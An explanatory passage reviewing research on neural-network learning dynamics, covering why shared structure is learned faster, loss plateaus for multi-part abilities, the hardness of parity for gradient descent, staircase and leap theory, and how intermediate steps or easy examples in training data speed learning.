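Tasks with separate inputs can reinforce each other, as they do in a network that Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) built in *The Neural Race Reduction*. The network has *M* groups of inputs and *M* groups of outputs. Each task maps one input group to one output group, and the mapping is the same for every pair. Gates switch off the input and output groups that the current task doesn't use, but all tasks share the hidden layers between them.

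The network could solve the problem with a separate internal pathway for each pair or with one pathway shared by all of them. The shared pathway learns faster. If *P* tasks use the same hidden pathway, its weights learn at a rate proportional to *P*, and the weights leading in and out learn at a rate proportional to √*P*. When the weights start small and balanced, the output therefore grows at a rate proportional to *P*^(2/3). With ten input groups and ten output groups, a pathway shared by all 100 pairs learns about 22 times as fast as a dedicated one at the same stage. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a race between pathways, which the most widely shared one wins.

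Once training covered about 40 per cent of the input-output pairs, the shared pathway reliably dominated, and the network also performed well on the pairs it had not trained on. Saxe and colleagues found the same threshold with real images, using rotated inputs and rearranged outputs to create up to 10,000 tasks. With large starting weights, the networks still learned the pairs they trained on but failed on the others.

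Tasks with separate inputs can help one another even without a common representation at the start, because one can form during training as the shared pathway learns faster. But the researchers specified the gates by hand, so the network never had to discover which inputs mattered or where to send the result. All its tasks also required exactly the same mapping. For an abstract rule in text, most of the difficulty may be recognising that a passage about stones and a passage about officers call for the same operation.

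### The strongest signals are often shallow

The most widely shared feature is one that every example has. A *bias term*, a number that a layer adds whatever its input, acts as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that a linear network with a bias term first learns the best answer it could give if it gave the same answer for every input. For squared error, this is the average of all the correct answers.

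They proved that this constant answer belongs to the strongest mode if the similarities between examples are positive and every example has the same total similarity to the whole set. Networks that classify images went through the same phase. Their outputs at first changed in nearly the same way for every image, and the networks began to distinguish between images only afterwards.

Image networks without bias terms also showed the early phase, because pictures of handwritten digits have a lot in common. When Rubruck and colleagues placed each class of digit in its own separate part of a larger image space, the classes no longer shared any inputs and the early phase disappeared. This is close to an experimental version of the calculation with separate inputs, in which removing the overlap removed the advantage.

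People showed a similar bias when they spent three days learning which plants belonged to which planets. Early on, they too readily chose the plants that were correct for many planets. The experiment can't show whether the bias came from the way people learn or from similarities among the pictures.

For a language model, the best constant answer is to predict every token at its overall frequency. Language models learn word frequencies early, which fits this pattern. *The Direction of Ignorance* found that fully trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models encode these frequencies along a single internal direction, so the structure remains after the models have learned much more.

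*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) found that the Pythia models learned simpler statistics first, starting with the frequencies of single tokens and then those of short sequences. It measured the loss of models saved at different stages of training on artificial text that matched only the frequencies of single tokens, or only those of pairs, triples or groups of four. Michaelov and colleagues cite a finding by Nguyen that rules built from counts of word sequences, with the best rule picked for each prediction, can match a trained model's top prediction up to 68 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the text.

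These regularities help on nearly every sentence, but they can also favor the worse of two sentences. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) discusses a pair in which one sentence is clearly better English. When each word is predicted only from the one before it, the worse sentence looks far more likely, with an average perplexity (a measure of surprise) of 96, against 1,351 for the better one. The paper proposes that a language model early in training behaves roughly like a table of word pairs, and links this to grammatical errors that persist. The link rests partly on qualitative judgement, since the researchers set aside 14 types of sentence for which they could not make a clear prediction or a well-controlled comparison.

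A signal can also be strong without being widely shared. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024) looked for the training images whose loss changed most between steps. Many contained a large, conspicuous feature that helped with one class and hurt with another. For example, a bright blue background usually appears behind a plane, but sometimes behind a bird.

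Only a small fraction of the images have a sky-coloured background, but it produces large activity in the network from the start, and therefore a steep slope in the loss. The network cannot yet use the shapes that distinguish birds from planes. Rosenfeld and Risteski tracked the effect by passing a plain sky-coloured block through an image network during training. The network quickly learned to use the colour. Its predictions then swung back and forth between planes and other classes, and it gradually relied less on the colour and more on other features.

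The later correction depended on the size of the training steps. When the steps were too small for the swings to begin, the network's response to such features kept growing. The researchers also found opposing signals in language models, such as whether a punctuation mark comes before or after the closing quotation mark.

So a structure can have a strong early signal because many tasks share it, as with word frequencies, or because it makes up a large part of the input, as with the sky. Either can happen whether or not the structure resembles reasoning.

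### Do general circuits get more reinforcement?

In 2022 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope gave a less mathematical reason why networks should favour widely shared structure. He wanted to explain why some small networks memorise their training examples and only much later answer unseen examples correctly. Pope argued that each training example pushes the network towards circuits that answer it correctly, so a circuit that answers many examples gets more of these pushes and recovers more easily when training on other examples disturbs it.

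In Pope's simplest example, a network could store two facts in two attention heads, one for each fact, or in a single head that handles both. Training reinforces the single head twice as often as either of the others, so he expected it to replace them.

Pope measured a circuit's generality by how many training examples it answers correctly, so a circuit for word frequencies counts as extremely general. He acknowledged that his single head would probably fail on anything new. He also conceded that shallow circuits form more easily, but he expected general circuits to overtake them later because training preserves general circuits better. His argument is therefore a reason to expect general circuits to prevail eventually, but not a reason to expect them first.

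Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had proposed a different explanation, in which the network's weights drift after memorising until they reach the general solution by chance, and the network then quickly starts using it to make confident predictions. He objected that Pope's mechanism weakens just when it is needed. Once memorised answers are mostly right, little loss remains, so even a circuit that would answer every example correctly gets only a small gradient. Likewise, learning slows in the linear solution as the remaining error shrinks.

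Shah agreed with much of Pope's picture of ordinary networks. He thought that shallow circuits in most of them probably do combine step by step into more general ones, and that this explains their smooth loss curves. He expected late, sudden generalisation only where no partly general circuit exists, so the network has to go straight from memorising to the true rule. He suggested testing his explanation by sharply increasing the size of the training steps once generalisation had begun. Others tried this and got inconsistent results, which Shah counted against his explanation.

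Another participant in the discussion questioned whether a general circuit could replace a shallow one. The shallow circuit already contributes correct answers, so removing it raises the loss, much as pulling an atom out of a grain of metal takes energy. One answer was that a large network could run both circuits and gradually shift its reliance from one to the other. The objector replied that this explains how a network discards one of two circuits it already has. It doesn't explain how the network built the general circuit in the first place, which the argument for early learning needs to explain.

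### A stronger signal does not save time in proportion

Even when sharing makes a structure's signal stronger, the network may learn that structure only slightly sooner. In Liu and colleagues' two-puzzle experiment, one puzzle appeared ten times as often as the other, but the rarer one took only about twice as long to learn. The network began to improve quickly on the rarer puzzle just as it finished learning the frequent one, a pattern Liu and colleagues call the *domino effect*.

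To find the cause, they simplified the problem to two tasks that require changes to the weights in independent directions, and compared three training methods. Under ordinary gradient descent, the delay in learning the second task grows in proportion to its rarity. Under *sign gradient descent*, each weight moves by the same fixed amount at every step, and the slope determines only the direction. The second task then takes at most about twice as long as the first, however rare it is. Adam, which they used to train the network on the puzzles, falls between the two.

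The reason is that sign gradient descent makes tasks compete. While the frequent task still has a large signal, it determines the direction in which almost every weight moves. As soon as the network has learned it, the rare task determines the direction instead and gets steps of full size. Liu and colleagues describe this with a model in which the speed of learning task *i* is proportional to

*p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ ÷ (sum of *p*ⱼ*r*ⱼ over all tasks + *N*₀),

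where *p* is a task's frequency, *r* is the part of it that the network has yet to learn, and *N*₀ represents wasted effort. If nothing is wasted, the speeds always add up to the same total. Two tasks together then take twice as long as one alone, and rarity affects only which of them has to wait.

With optimizers such as Adam, a structure that helps a hundred times as often as another isn't necessarily learned close to a hundred times sooner, and a model can learn a rare ability soon after the common ones.

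Frequency doesn't always determine the order either. Liu and colleagues also trained a network on two small puzzles and a third that combined them, all equally frequent. The network again learned them in sequence, because the third puzzle depended on the other two.

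## What happens to an ability that pays off only when all its parts exist?

If an ability needs several components at once, sharing it among more tasks may do little to make it appear earlier. Sharing multiplies the training signal, but when the components start out weak, each extra component can multiply the time needed to learn the ability by a much larger factor. Small networks show long plateaus on tasks where the parts help little until all of them are present. However, researchers designed those tasks to work this way, and general reasoning may not.

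### A product of components

The earlier example of two small weights multiplied together extends to any number of components. Suppose an ability has *n* components, each with a size between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully working), and its output is the product of their sizes. The correct output is 1, and every component starts at the same small size *ε*. This illustrates what happens when components multiply, but it doesn't describe any real ability.

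Let *s* be how much the training data reward the complete ability, which rises when more tasks use it. Gradient descent pushes each component in proportion to *s*, to the remaining error and to the product of all the *other* components. Components that start equal stay equal, and their common size *a* follows

d*a*/d*t* = *s* × *a*ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − *a*ⁿ)

Early in training the last factor is almost 1, so the signal for each component is about *s* × *a*ⁿ⁻¹. At a size of 0.1, this is 0.1*s* for an ability with two components and 0.00001*s* for one with six. The wait before the ability appears is approximately

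ln(1/*ε*) ÷ *s* for two components, and

1 ÷ [*s* × (*n* − 2) × *ε*^(*n* − 2)] for three or more.

The table gives the half-way and rise times of the output when every component starts at 0.1.

| Components | Output at the start | Half-way time, *s* = 1 | Rise time, *s* = 1 | Half-way time, *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 50 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
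| 6 | 0.000001 | 2,500 | 1.5 | 250 |

If sharing makes the six-part ability ten times as rewarding, its wait falls from 2,500 to 250. That is still over a hundred times the wait for a two-part ability with a tenth of the reward. To be learned at the same time as the two-part ability, the six-part ability would need about 1,100 times the reward. Sharing only multiplies the signal, while the number of components that must exist together enters as an exponent.

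The six-part ability also arrives abruptly. Half-way through the wait, each component has grown only from 0.1 to 0.12, and the output is still about 3 millionths. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent then takes less than a thousandth as long as the wait. A larger *s* shortens the wait and the rise by the same factor, so a widely shared ability arrives sooner, but its rise is just as short relative to its wait.

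Sharing matters more when two abilities have the same number of components. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) analysed values that are each a product of equal factors, and calculated how small the factors must start for the network to learn a larger value before a smaller one. Suppose a value of 1.1 must be 90 per cent complete before a value of 1 is 10 per cent complete. Their equations require each factor to start below about 0.00000000006 if each value has two factors, but 0.05 is small enough if each has four. A modest advantage from sharing can therefore put one many-part ability well ahead of another.

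These figures assume ordinary gradient descent. Under the sign method that Liu and colleagues studied, a tiny signal would move a component as fast as a large one, unless another task or noise determined the direction of the step.

### The same waiting times in deep networks

The layers of a deep network multiply much like the components in the illustration, because each layer passes on only part of the signal it receives. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived how long such a network takes to leave its first plateau when the first *r* layers start with weights of a small size *ε* and the rest start with weights of ordinary size. The wait doesn't depend on *ε* when *r* is 1. It grows with ln(1/*ε*) when *r* is 2 and with 1/*ε*^(*r* − 2) when *r* is 3 or more, as in the product model.

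A stronger correlation between inputs and answers shortens the wait in proportion but leaves the exponent unchanged. The number of weak layers matters more than the total number of layers, which affects only a constant factor. By analogy, an ability with ten components, eight of which already work, would behave like one with two components.

Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula for one to six weak layers. For each number of layers, they used the smallest starting size to set one constant, then predicted the waits for the other sizes. The predictions closely matched the simulated training. In *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae derived the same dependence on starting size for linear networks. They also found that once a network has left the plateau, extra layers can make the loss fall faster on targets that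 rely heavily on faint features of the input, so a long wait doesn't imply slow learning afterwards.

As in shallower networks, the long delay before learning depends on starting with small weights. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to 100 layers on handwritten digits. With suitable starting weights and a learning rate tuned to each depth, learning times levelled off as the networks got deeper.

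Rawal and DeWeese also assume that the inputs have some direct correlation with the correct answer. The product model relies on a similar assumption, since every component always gets a push in the right direction, however weak. In some tasks, the inputs have no direct correlation with the correct answer.

### A task with no partial credit

In the *subset parity* problem, the input is a string of random bits (zeros and ones), and the answer is "odd" if a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones and "even" otherwise. Kim and colleagues' networks failed to leave the plateau on this kind of task.

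Suppose there are ten bits and the hidden subset is bits 1, 4 and 7. A learner has worked out that bits 1 and 4 matter, and in the current example both are ones. If bit 7 is a zero, the subset contains two ones and the answer is "even"; if bit 7 is a one, the answer is "odd". Bit 7 is equally likely to be either, so the learner is right half the time, no better than if it knew nothing about the subset. The same is true of every example and every incomplete part of the subset.

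A guess with one wrong bit is just as useless, since a learner who bets on bits 1, 4 and 8 is also right exactly half the time. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the correlation between a guessed parity and the true answer is 1 if the guess is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The learner's accuracy therefore doesn't show when some of the bits are correct.

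Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that the gradient contains very little information about the hidden subset.

1. The hidden subset affects the gradient only through the correlation between the correct answers and the way the network's output responds to small changes in its weights.
2. That response has a limited average squared size, *G*².
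3. Parities of different subsets are uncorrelated with each other, so the response cannot correlate strongly with many of them. Its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most *G*².
4. With *N* bits there are 2^*N* possible subsets, so the average squared correlation is at most *G*² ÷ 2^*N*.

For 30 bits there are about a billion subsets, so the part of the gradient that distinguishes the true subset from the others has a typical size of at most *G* ÷ 33,000. The argument doesn't depend on the network's design, so extra layers or neurons don't remove the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network large enough to represent the answer for any subset. At around 30 bits, it did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

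The problem is easier if only a few bits matter. Among 50 bits there are 1,225 possible pairs, 19,600 sets of three and about 15.9 million sets of six. When *k* of *N* bits matter, gradient descent with a constant amount of noise needs a number of computational steps that grows at least as fast as *N* raised to a power proportional to *k*, so the number of parts the learner must find together is again in the exponent.

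Barak and colleagues found that many types of network can solve small cases, with up to 30 bits and up to four relevant bits. The number of training steps grew roughly as the theory suggests. In most of the networks, the error stayed nearly flat for a long time and then dropped quickly. The weights can move toward the solution during this plateau even though the error barely changes.

They also analysed a network that multiplies *k* weighted sums of its inputs. Each relevant weight follows the same equation as a component early in the product model. When *k* is at least 3 and there are many inputs, the error stays at 49 per cent or more for almost all of the training time, where 50 per cent is chance. The share of training time needed to go from there to nearly perfect shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

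### What exactly is hard about parity

The result applies when a learner has to find an *unknown* subset from gradients that average over many examples and contain some noise or rounding error. Parity can be easy when one of these conditions is missing.

A network can compute a parity once its weights are right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that learning a parity isn't difficult if the subset of bits is known in advance, because one can then design a network for it. Their example is the parity of *all* the bits, which a suitable network can learn.

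Finding an unknown subset is also easy with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, instead of gradient descent. Each example gives a linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For 30 bits, 60 random examples are enough to identify the subset, with about a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. A language model that had learned this method could in principle solve a parity puzzle in its input without any training on parity. The method fails if even a small share of the answers are wrong, and researchers believe that the problem with such errors is hard for every algorithm.

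Even gradient descent can learn parities if each update uses a single example instead of an average over many. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) constructed, for any efficient learning algorithm, a network that imitates it when trained on one example at a time. Such a network can learn parities even with a moderate amount of noise. With the same kind of noise, gradient descent on the full data or on large enough batches cannot learn them efficiently from any starting weights.

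Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that the boundary depends on how precisely the computer calculates gradients. If the rounding error is *ρ*, the imitation works for batches smaller than 1 ÷ (8*ρ*) examples but is impossible in general for batches much larger than ln(*N*) ÷ *ρ*². When *ρ* is 0.001, the first limit is 125 examples and the second is on the order of a million times ln(*N*).

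These constructions show that gradient descent can learn parity in some cases. But they rely on starting weights that already encode a learning procedure, which ordinary random weights don't.

### Waiting to use a second clue

Parity is an extreme case because a partial answer doesn't help. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, studied a milder case, in which a network can do fairly well with one clue but needs a second to finish the task. The network receives a six-character string and a two-character *selector*, and must produce a four-character answer. Each string has *K* possible answers, and the selector determines which is correct. This is like a directory that lists 20 phone numbers under each name, where the selector gives the position in the list.

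If a network ignores the selector, the best it can do is assign equal probability to each of the *K* answers, which gives a loss of ln *K*. Using both clues can bring the loss to zero. Sahasrabudhe trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with about 600,000 weights. Its loss fell to almost exactly ln *K* within a few hundred steps and typically stayed there for thousands more before dropping close to zero. The plateau was within a few per cent of ln *K* for values of *K* from 3 to 36.

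The length of the plateau depended on the number of combinations of string and selector in the training data. With 10,000 combinations, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps whether each string had 5, 10, 20 or 36 possible answers. With 20,000, it lasted about 3,950 steps, again for every *K*. Over a wider range, its length grew slightly faster than in proportion to the number of combinations, from 450 steps for 3,000 combinations to 8,750 steps for 36,000.

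This result helps distinguish an ability's benefit from its signal. Learning to use the selector removes 1.6 units of loss when *K* is 5 and 3.6 when *K* is 36, but the larger benefit didn't lead to earlier learning.

Larger training steps didn't shorten the wait either. Raising the step size about sevenfold made it 3.6 times as long, and at a still higher setting the network failed to learn the task. Smaller batches, which make the gradient noisier, also delayed the drop, by a factor of up to 1.8 measured by data processed. Sahasrabudhe interprets this as noise keeping the network near the simpler solution. Measurements of the loss surface fit this interpretation, since the plateau was a saddle that curved hundreds of times less in the downward direction than in its steepest direction.

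Sahasrabudhe tested 200 of the strings at several stages to see whether the network solved them one by one. Half-way through the wait, the network had not reached 80 per cent accuracy on any string. Its average accuracy was 15 per cent with 10 possible answers and 8 per cent with 20, only slightly above chance. By one and a half times the wait, it was at least 80 per cent accurate on 99 per cent of the strings with 10 possible answers and on 87 per cent with 20. This suggests that the network learned a shared way of using the selector rather than a separate solution for each string. But the change still took about half as long as the wait before it.

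The network began to use the selector well before the loss dropped, by about half the length of the wait on average. Sahasrabudhe detected this by shuffling the selectors between examples and checking whether the predictions got worse.

One variant used two selectors, the first to choose one of five groups and the second to choose one of the four answers in that group. The loss fell straight from the plateau for 20 possible answers to almost zero. There was no second plateau where the network had learned only one selector, although either one alone would have narrowed down the answer.

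Most of these results come from single runs, and where Sahasrabudhe repeated a run with different random starts, the wait varied considerably. The cause of the plateau is uncertain. Sahasrabudhe tested seven hypotheses, including that the network covers the strings one at a time and that noise helps it escape the plateau, and none held up. The experiment shows that a network can train for a long time before combining two clues, but it doesn't confirm that the wait follows the product model.

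### What changes while the loss is flat

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked inside small transformers as they learned simple procedures. In the main task, the network receives 16 numbers and must output the first, followed by the remainder when the sum of each neighbouring pair is divided by 17. Other tasks included adding numbers of up to four digits, keeping a running total, rearranging a list and counting how often each item occurs.

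On several of these tasks, the network learned an easy part of the procedure and then stalled. In the main task, it soon copied the first number correctly but got most of the sums wrong. When adding numbers, it learned the final carry, which is the leading 0 or 1 of the result. When rearranging a list, it produced the right items in the wrong order. It plateaued only very briefly when copying or reversing a whole list.

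The network's outputs also became repetitive. In the main task, the share of outputs that matched the next one rose to about 80 per cent within roughly 50 steps. At the same time, the network's internal representations of different positions became almost identical, with an average similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. When Gopalani and Hu gave a network a task whose correct answer was to repeat the first number, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

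To add two neighbouring numbers, the attention head has to attend to those two positions and ignore the others. Meanwhile, the share of its attention on those two positions rose steadily from near zero to about 80 per cent, and it was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly changed.

Gopalani and Hu then intervened in the training to test whether attention was holding the network back. Multiplying the attention on the right positions by ten sped up learning, while reducing it to a half or a fifth prolonged the plateau. When they gave the network the attention weights from a trained model and trained the remaining layers from scratch, the plateau disappeared. It remained when they instead supplied the trained layers that process each position separately, or those that encode the numbers.

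This agrees with the product model in one respect, since a component can improve with almost no effect on the loss until other parts can use the improvement. But if all components were equally weak, supplying *any* of them should shorten the wait considerably. In the illustration, going from six missing components to five reduces the wait from 2,500 to about 330. In the experiment, most of the wait was for one slow component, and the others developed quickly once it was there.

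Gopalani and Hu found some of the same symptoms in language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between internal representations rose above 0.9 within a few training steps, and many outputs consisted of one repeated token. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 by step 600. So language models pass through a similar state very early, but these results don't show whether they later plateau before they learn to reason.

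### Why general reasoning may be different

In all these experiments, the researchers chose how the answer depends on its parts. Parity has no partial credit because the bits are independent coin flips and the subset is hidden. Barak and colleagues note that networks can learn parities efficiently from other kinds of input. The experiments don't show how far real tasks in language or programming contain searches like parity.

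Incomplete reasoning often helps to predict ordinary text. Suppose a detective story gives three clues that together identify the murderer. A reader who understands two of them may rule out most of the suspects, and so predict the name in the last chapter better than a reader who understands none. If a model's partial reasoning lowers the loss in this way, the model gets a training signal before the ability is complete.

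Each small network also had only one task. A network that trains only on sums of neighbouring numbers can learn where to look only from those sums. A language model trains on many kinds of text, and it may learn from passages that need no reasoning how to find the relevant earlier words.

Starting with partly built components would shorten the wait considerably. In the product model, if the six components start at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the wait falls from 2,500 to about 4 with the same reward. The case that reasoning appears late and abruptly therefore depends less on how many components reasoning has than on how many are still weak when the complete ability would first be useful.

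The experiments don't rule out that case either. General reasoning might need several components that are useful for nothing else in the data, or a way of combining familiar components that is useless until it is nearly right. Sahasrabudhe's network with two selectors learned both together even though each would have helped on its own, so having parts that are useful separately doesn't guarantee that an ability will be learned gradually.

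## What changes if the parts are useful on their own?

The product model has long waits because no component lowers the loss until the others work. If each component also helps a little by itself, most of the wait disappears. This is the main reply to the argument that general reasoning must come late. It is a weaker reply to the claim that reasoning arrives abruptly, because a complete ability can still appear quickly once its parts work.

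### A small reward for each part

Take the six-part ability again, with every component starting at 0.1 and *s* equal to 1. Suppose that each component also has some other use in the training data, which pushes it upwards at a constant rate of 0.05. Until the ability is nearly complete, the components' common size *a* follows

d*a*/d*t* = 0.05 + *a*⁵

At the start, *a*⁵ is 0.00001, so the push from a component's own use is 5,000 times the push from the complete ability. The components reach full size at about time 9.5, compared with 2,500 when they aren't useful on their own. Much smaller rewards for a component's own use also shorten this time.

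| Reward for each component alone | Wait for the complete ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 |
| 0.0005 | 270 |
| 0.005 | 54 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 |

The ability still arrives fairly abruptly. With a reward of 0.05, its output stays below 3 per cent for the first four fifths of the wait, then rises from 10 to 90 per cent in a time of about 1.2. The rise takes roughly an eighth as long as the wait, compared with less than a thousandth without the rewards. The change is less abrupt only because the wait is so much shorter, not because the rise is slower, since it took 1.5 without the rewards.

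The answer also depends on how many of the six parts are useful on their own. If three are, the wait is roughly 20, because the other three behave like a three-part ability. If only one is, the wait is still about 340.

### Staircases and leaps

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, made this idea precise for networks that have to find a few relevant inputs among many. Each of *N* inputs is +1 or −1 at random, and the correct answer depends on only a few of them. In this notation, the parity of three bits is their product. Compare two targets:

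*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃

Both tasks depend on the same three inputs. On the first task, the network gains nothing until it uses all three. On the second, *x*₁ alone accounts for a third of the variation in the answer, so the network can learn it straight away. After that, *x*₂ becomes useful, because the middle term equals *x*₂ when *x*₁ is +1 and −*x*₂ when *x*₁ is −1. Learning *x*₂ then makes *x*₃ useful in the same way.

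A target has the *merged-staircase property* if one can order its terms so that each adds at most one new input. The terms don't have to form a single chain. For example, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ has the property, because the last term uses only inputs that have already appeared. The target *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ lacks it, because its second term adds both *x*₂ and *x*₃.

Abbe and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer network that sees each training example once can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to *N* only if the target has this property. Almost every target with the property can be learned from that many examples. The exceptions are targets whose terms have exactly balanced weights, one of which is discussed below.

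In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), the same three researchers asked what happens when a step is missing. They defined the *leap* of a target as the largest number of new inputs that any term brings in, with the terms ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase above has leap 1, and the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ has leap 3. The target *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆*x*₇ has leap 4, because its last term brings in four new inputs.

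They conjecture that a target with leap *L* takes about *N*^(*L* − 1) training steps, or about *N* steps if the leap is 1. The table gives these estimates, without constants or logarithmic factors, for three targets that depend on the same six of 100 inputs.

| Target | Leap | Training steps | For *N* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 6 | *N*⁵ | 10 billion |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 3 | *N*² | 10,000 |
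| All six steps, from *x*₁ to *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 1 | *N* | 100 |

Adding one intermediate term makes learning about a million times faster in this example. The network has more to learn, but the extra term provides a signal for half of the inputs that the longer product needs.

Abbe and colleagues illustrated the process with a network of 300 neurons and 100 inputs. The target had four terms, the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in separate drops with plateaus between them, as the network found one group of inputs after another. The later plateaus were far longer than the first, as expected from leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

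Only part of the conjecture has been proved. The proof covers a class of targets with normally distributed inputs instead of +1 and −1. It applies to two-layer networks trained one layer after the other, with limits on how large the weights can grow. Within that setting, the largest leap determines the total number of steps. It remains open whether the network still learns in distinct stages when a smaller leap follows a larger one. For inputs of +1 and −1, a matching lower bound on time has been proved, but it applies to an idealised class of algorithms that learn from noisy averages, not to ordinary training on single examples.

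If the conjecture is right, reasoning can be learned late even if most of its components are useful on their own. One large leap is enough to delay it, because the longest plateau accounts for most of the total time. We can't use the theory to determine how large the leap is for reasoning in text, because it assumes independent inputs, and the words in a text depend heavily on each other.

### Progress that the loss does not show

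A network doesn't search at random even when it is learning parity, which has no intermediate terms. In their parity experiments, Barak and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values. This distance grew steadily while the loss and accuracy barely changed.

The network doesn't seem to find the solution by trying random ones until one works. If it did, some runs would succeed almost immediately, since a random guess is as likely to be right on the first try as on any later one. Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes over a million runs. Runs with the same starting weights but different training examples also finished at similar times. Beyond a certain size, wider networks were no faster, although more neurons would have meant more guesses.

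Their explanation is that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits. A neuron can pick up this difference because it responds to all the bits at once, which a guess at the subset does not. For a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, the gap between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant bits is on the order of *N*^(−(*k* − 1)/2), where *N* is the total number of bits and *k* is the number of relevant ones. With 50 bits, 3 of them relevant, the gap is about a fiftieth. This difference hardly affects the answers at first, but training amplifies it step by step.

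Even here, learning can be gradual. In two of the designs, which used 100 and 1,000 neurons that raise their input to a power, the error fell roughly in a straight line, with no plateau.

Learning can therefore be gradual in the weights without looking gradual in the behaviour. In the product model with a reward of 0.05, each component grows at a nearly constant rate and reaches about a third of its full size halfway through the wait. The output at that point is still below 0.2 per cent, so the ability seems to appear suddenly later.

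Whether progress inside the network or change in its answers matters more depends on the purpose. Researchers who want a warning of a new ability could look for progress inside the network, but the distance the weights have moved shows only that the network is learning something, not what. In a model learning thousands of things at once, that distance would be hard to interpret. Training that corrects a model's answers has little to correct until the new ability affects those answers.

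### How training data can supply the missing rewards

In a parity problem, there is no reward for computing only the parts, but a teacher can add one. Kim and Suzuki (2025) did this in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* by including intermediate results in the training data. For example, a network can find the parity of eight bits by computing the parity of each of four pairs, combining the four results into two, and combining those to get the answer.

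This makes the search much smaller. If 32 of 64 bits matter, there are about 1.8 billion billion possible subsets, but for each step the network only has to pick the right pair out of a few thousand. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can then learn the whole procedure in a single gradient update, given enough examples. Their transformer is unusually well suited to the task because a fixed part of it already turns the average of two bits into their parity, so it only has to learn which two positions to combine.

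They also trained four versions of the transformer in a more ordinary way, on 100,000 examples with 32 relevant bits. The version trained only on final answers made no progress. A second version was also trained on the intermediate results, but had to compute each step from its own earlier outputs. It got better at the intermediate steps, but its errors accumulated and its final answers never improved.

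The third version received the correct earlier steps during training, a method called *teacher forcing*, and solved the problem. The fourth did not receive those steps, but a filter blocked each level of the calculation until the level below produced useful results. It also solved the problem, learning one level after another.

Training data can help without showing any steps if some of the problems are short. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of lookups that alternate between facts in the input and facts the network has to learn. Suppose we read that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, we also have to know that quarterbacks play football.

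If the training data contain only chains of *k* such steps, the resources needed to learn the task grow exponentially with *k*. Wang and colleagues proved this for *statistical query* algorithms, which learn from approximate averages over the data and serve as a model of gradient descent. They also proved that a transformer can learn the task with resources that grow only as a power of *k* if the data include chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to *k* steps. Each layer then learns to join two chains of the length that the previous layer can handle. This works whether the short chains come first or all lengths are mixed together.

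This example is more like reasoning than parity is, and it matches the product model with added rewards. Following a short chain is useful on its own and is also part of following a longer one.

Easy cases can make parity learnable even when the data contain only inputs and final answers. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, trained a two-layer network to find the parity of 25 bits out of 50. The network failed when the bits were random. When they replaced half of the examples with ones in which each bit had a 98 per cent chance of being +1, ordinary training succeeded, even with a few per cent of the answers wrong.

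The easy examples work because on average only one of their 50 bits is −1. About 37 per cent of them have exactly one −1, and in those the answer directly shows whether that bit matters. More generally, if the average value of each bit is *μ*, then the covariance between a bit and the correct answer is

*μ*^(*k* − 1) − *μ*^(*k* + 1) for a relevant bit, and 0 for an irrelevant one.

For 25 relevant bits and an average of 0.96, the first value is about 0.03. For evenly random bits, both are zero. The change in the data makes each relevant bit slightly useful on its own, which gives the parity a staircase structure.

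A network trained only on the easy examples did not learn the parity of evenly random bits, even after a million steps, presumably because too few of those examples required combining many −1s.

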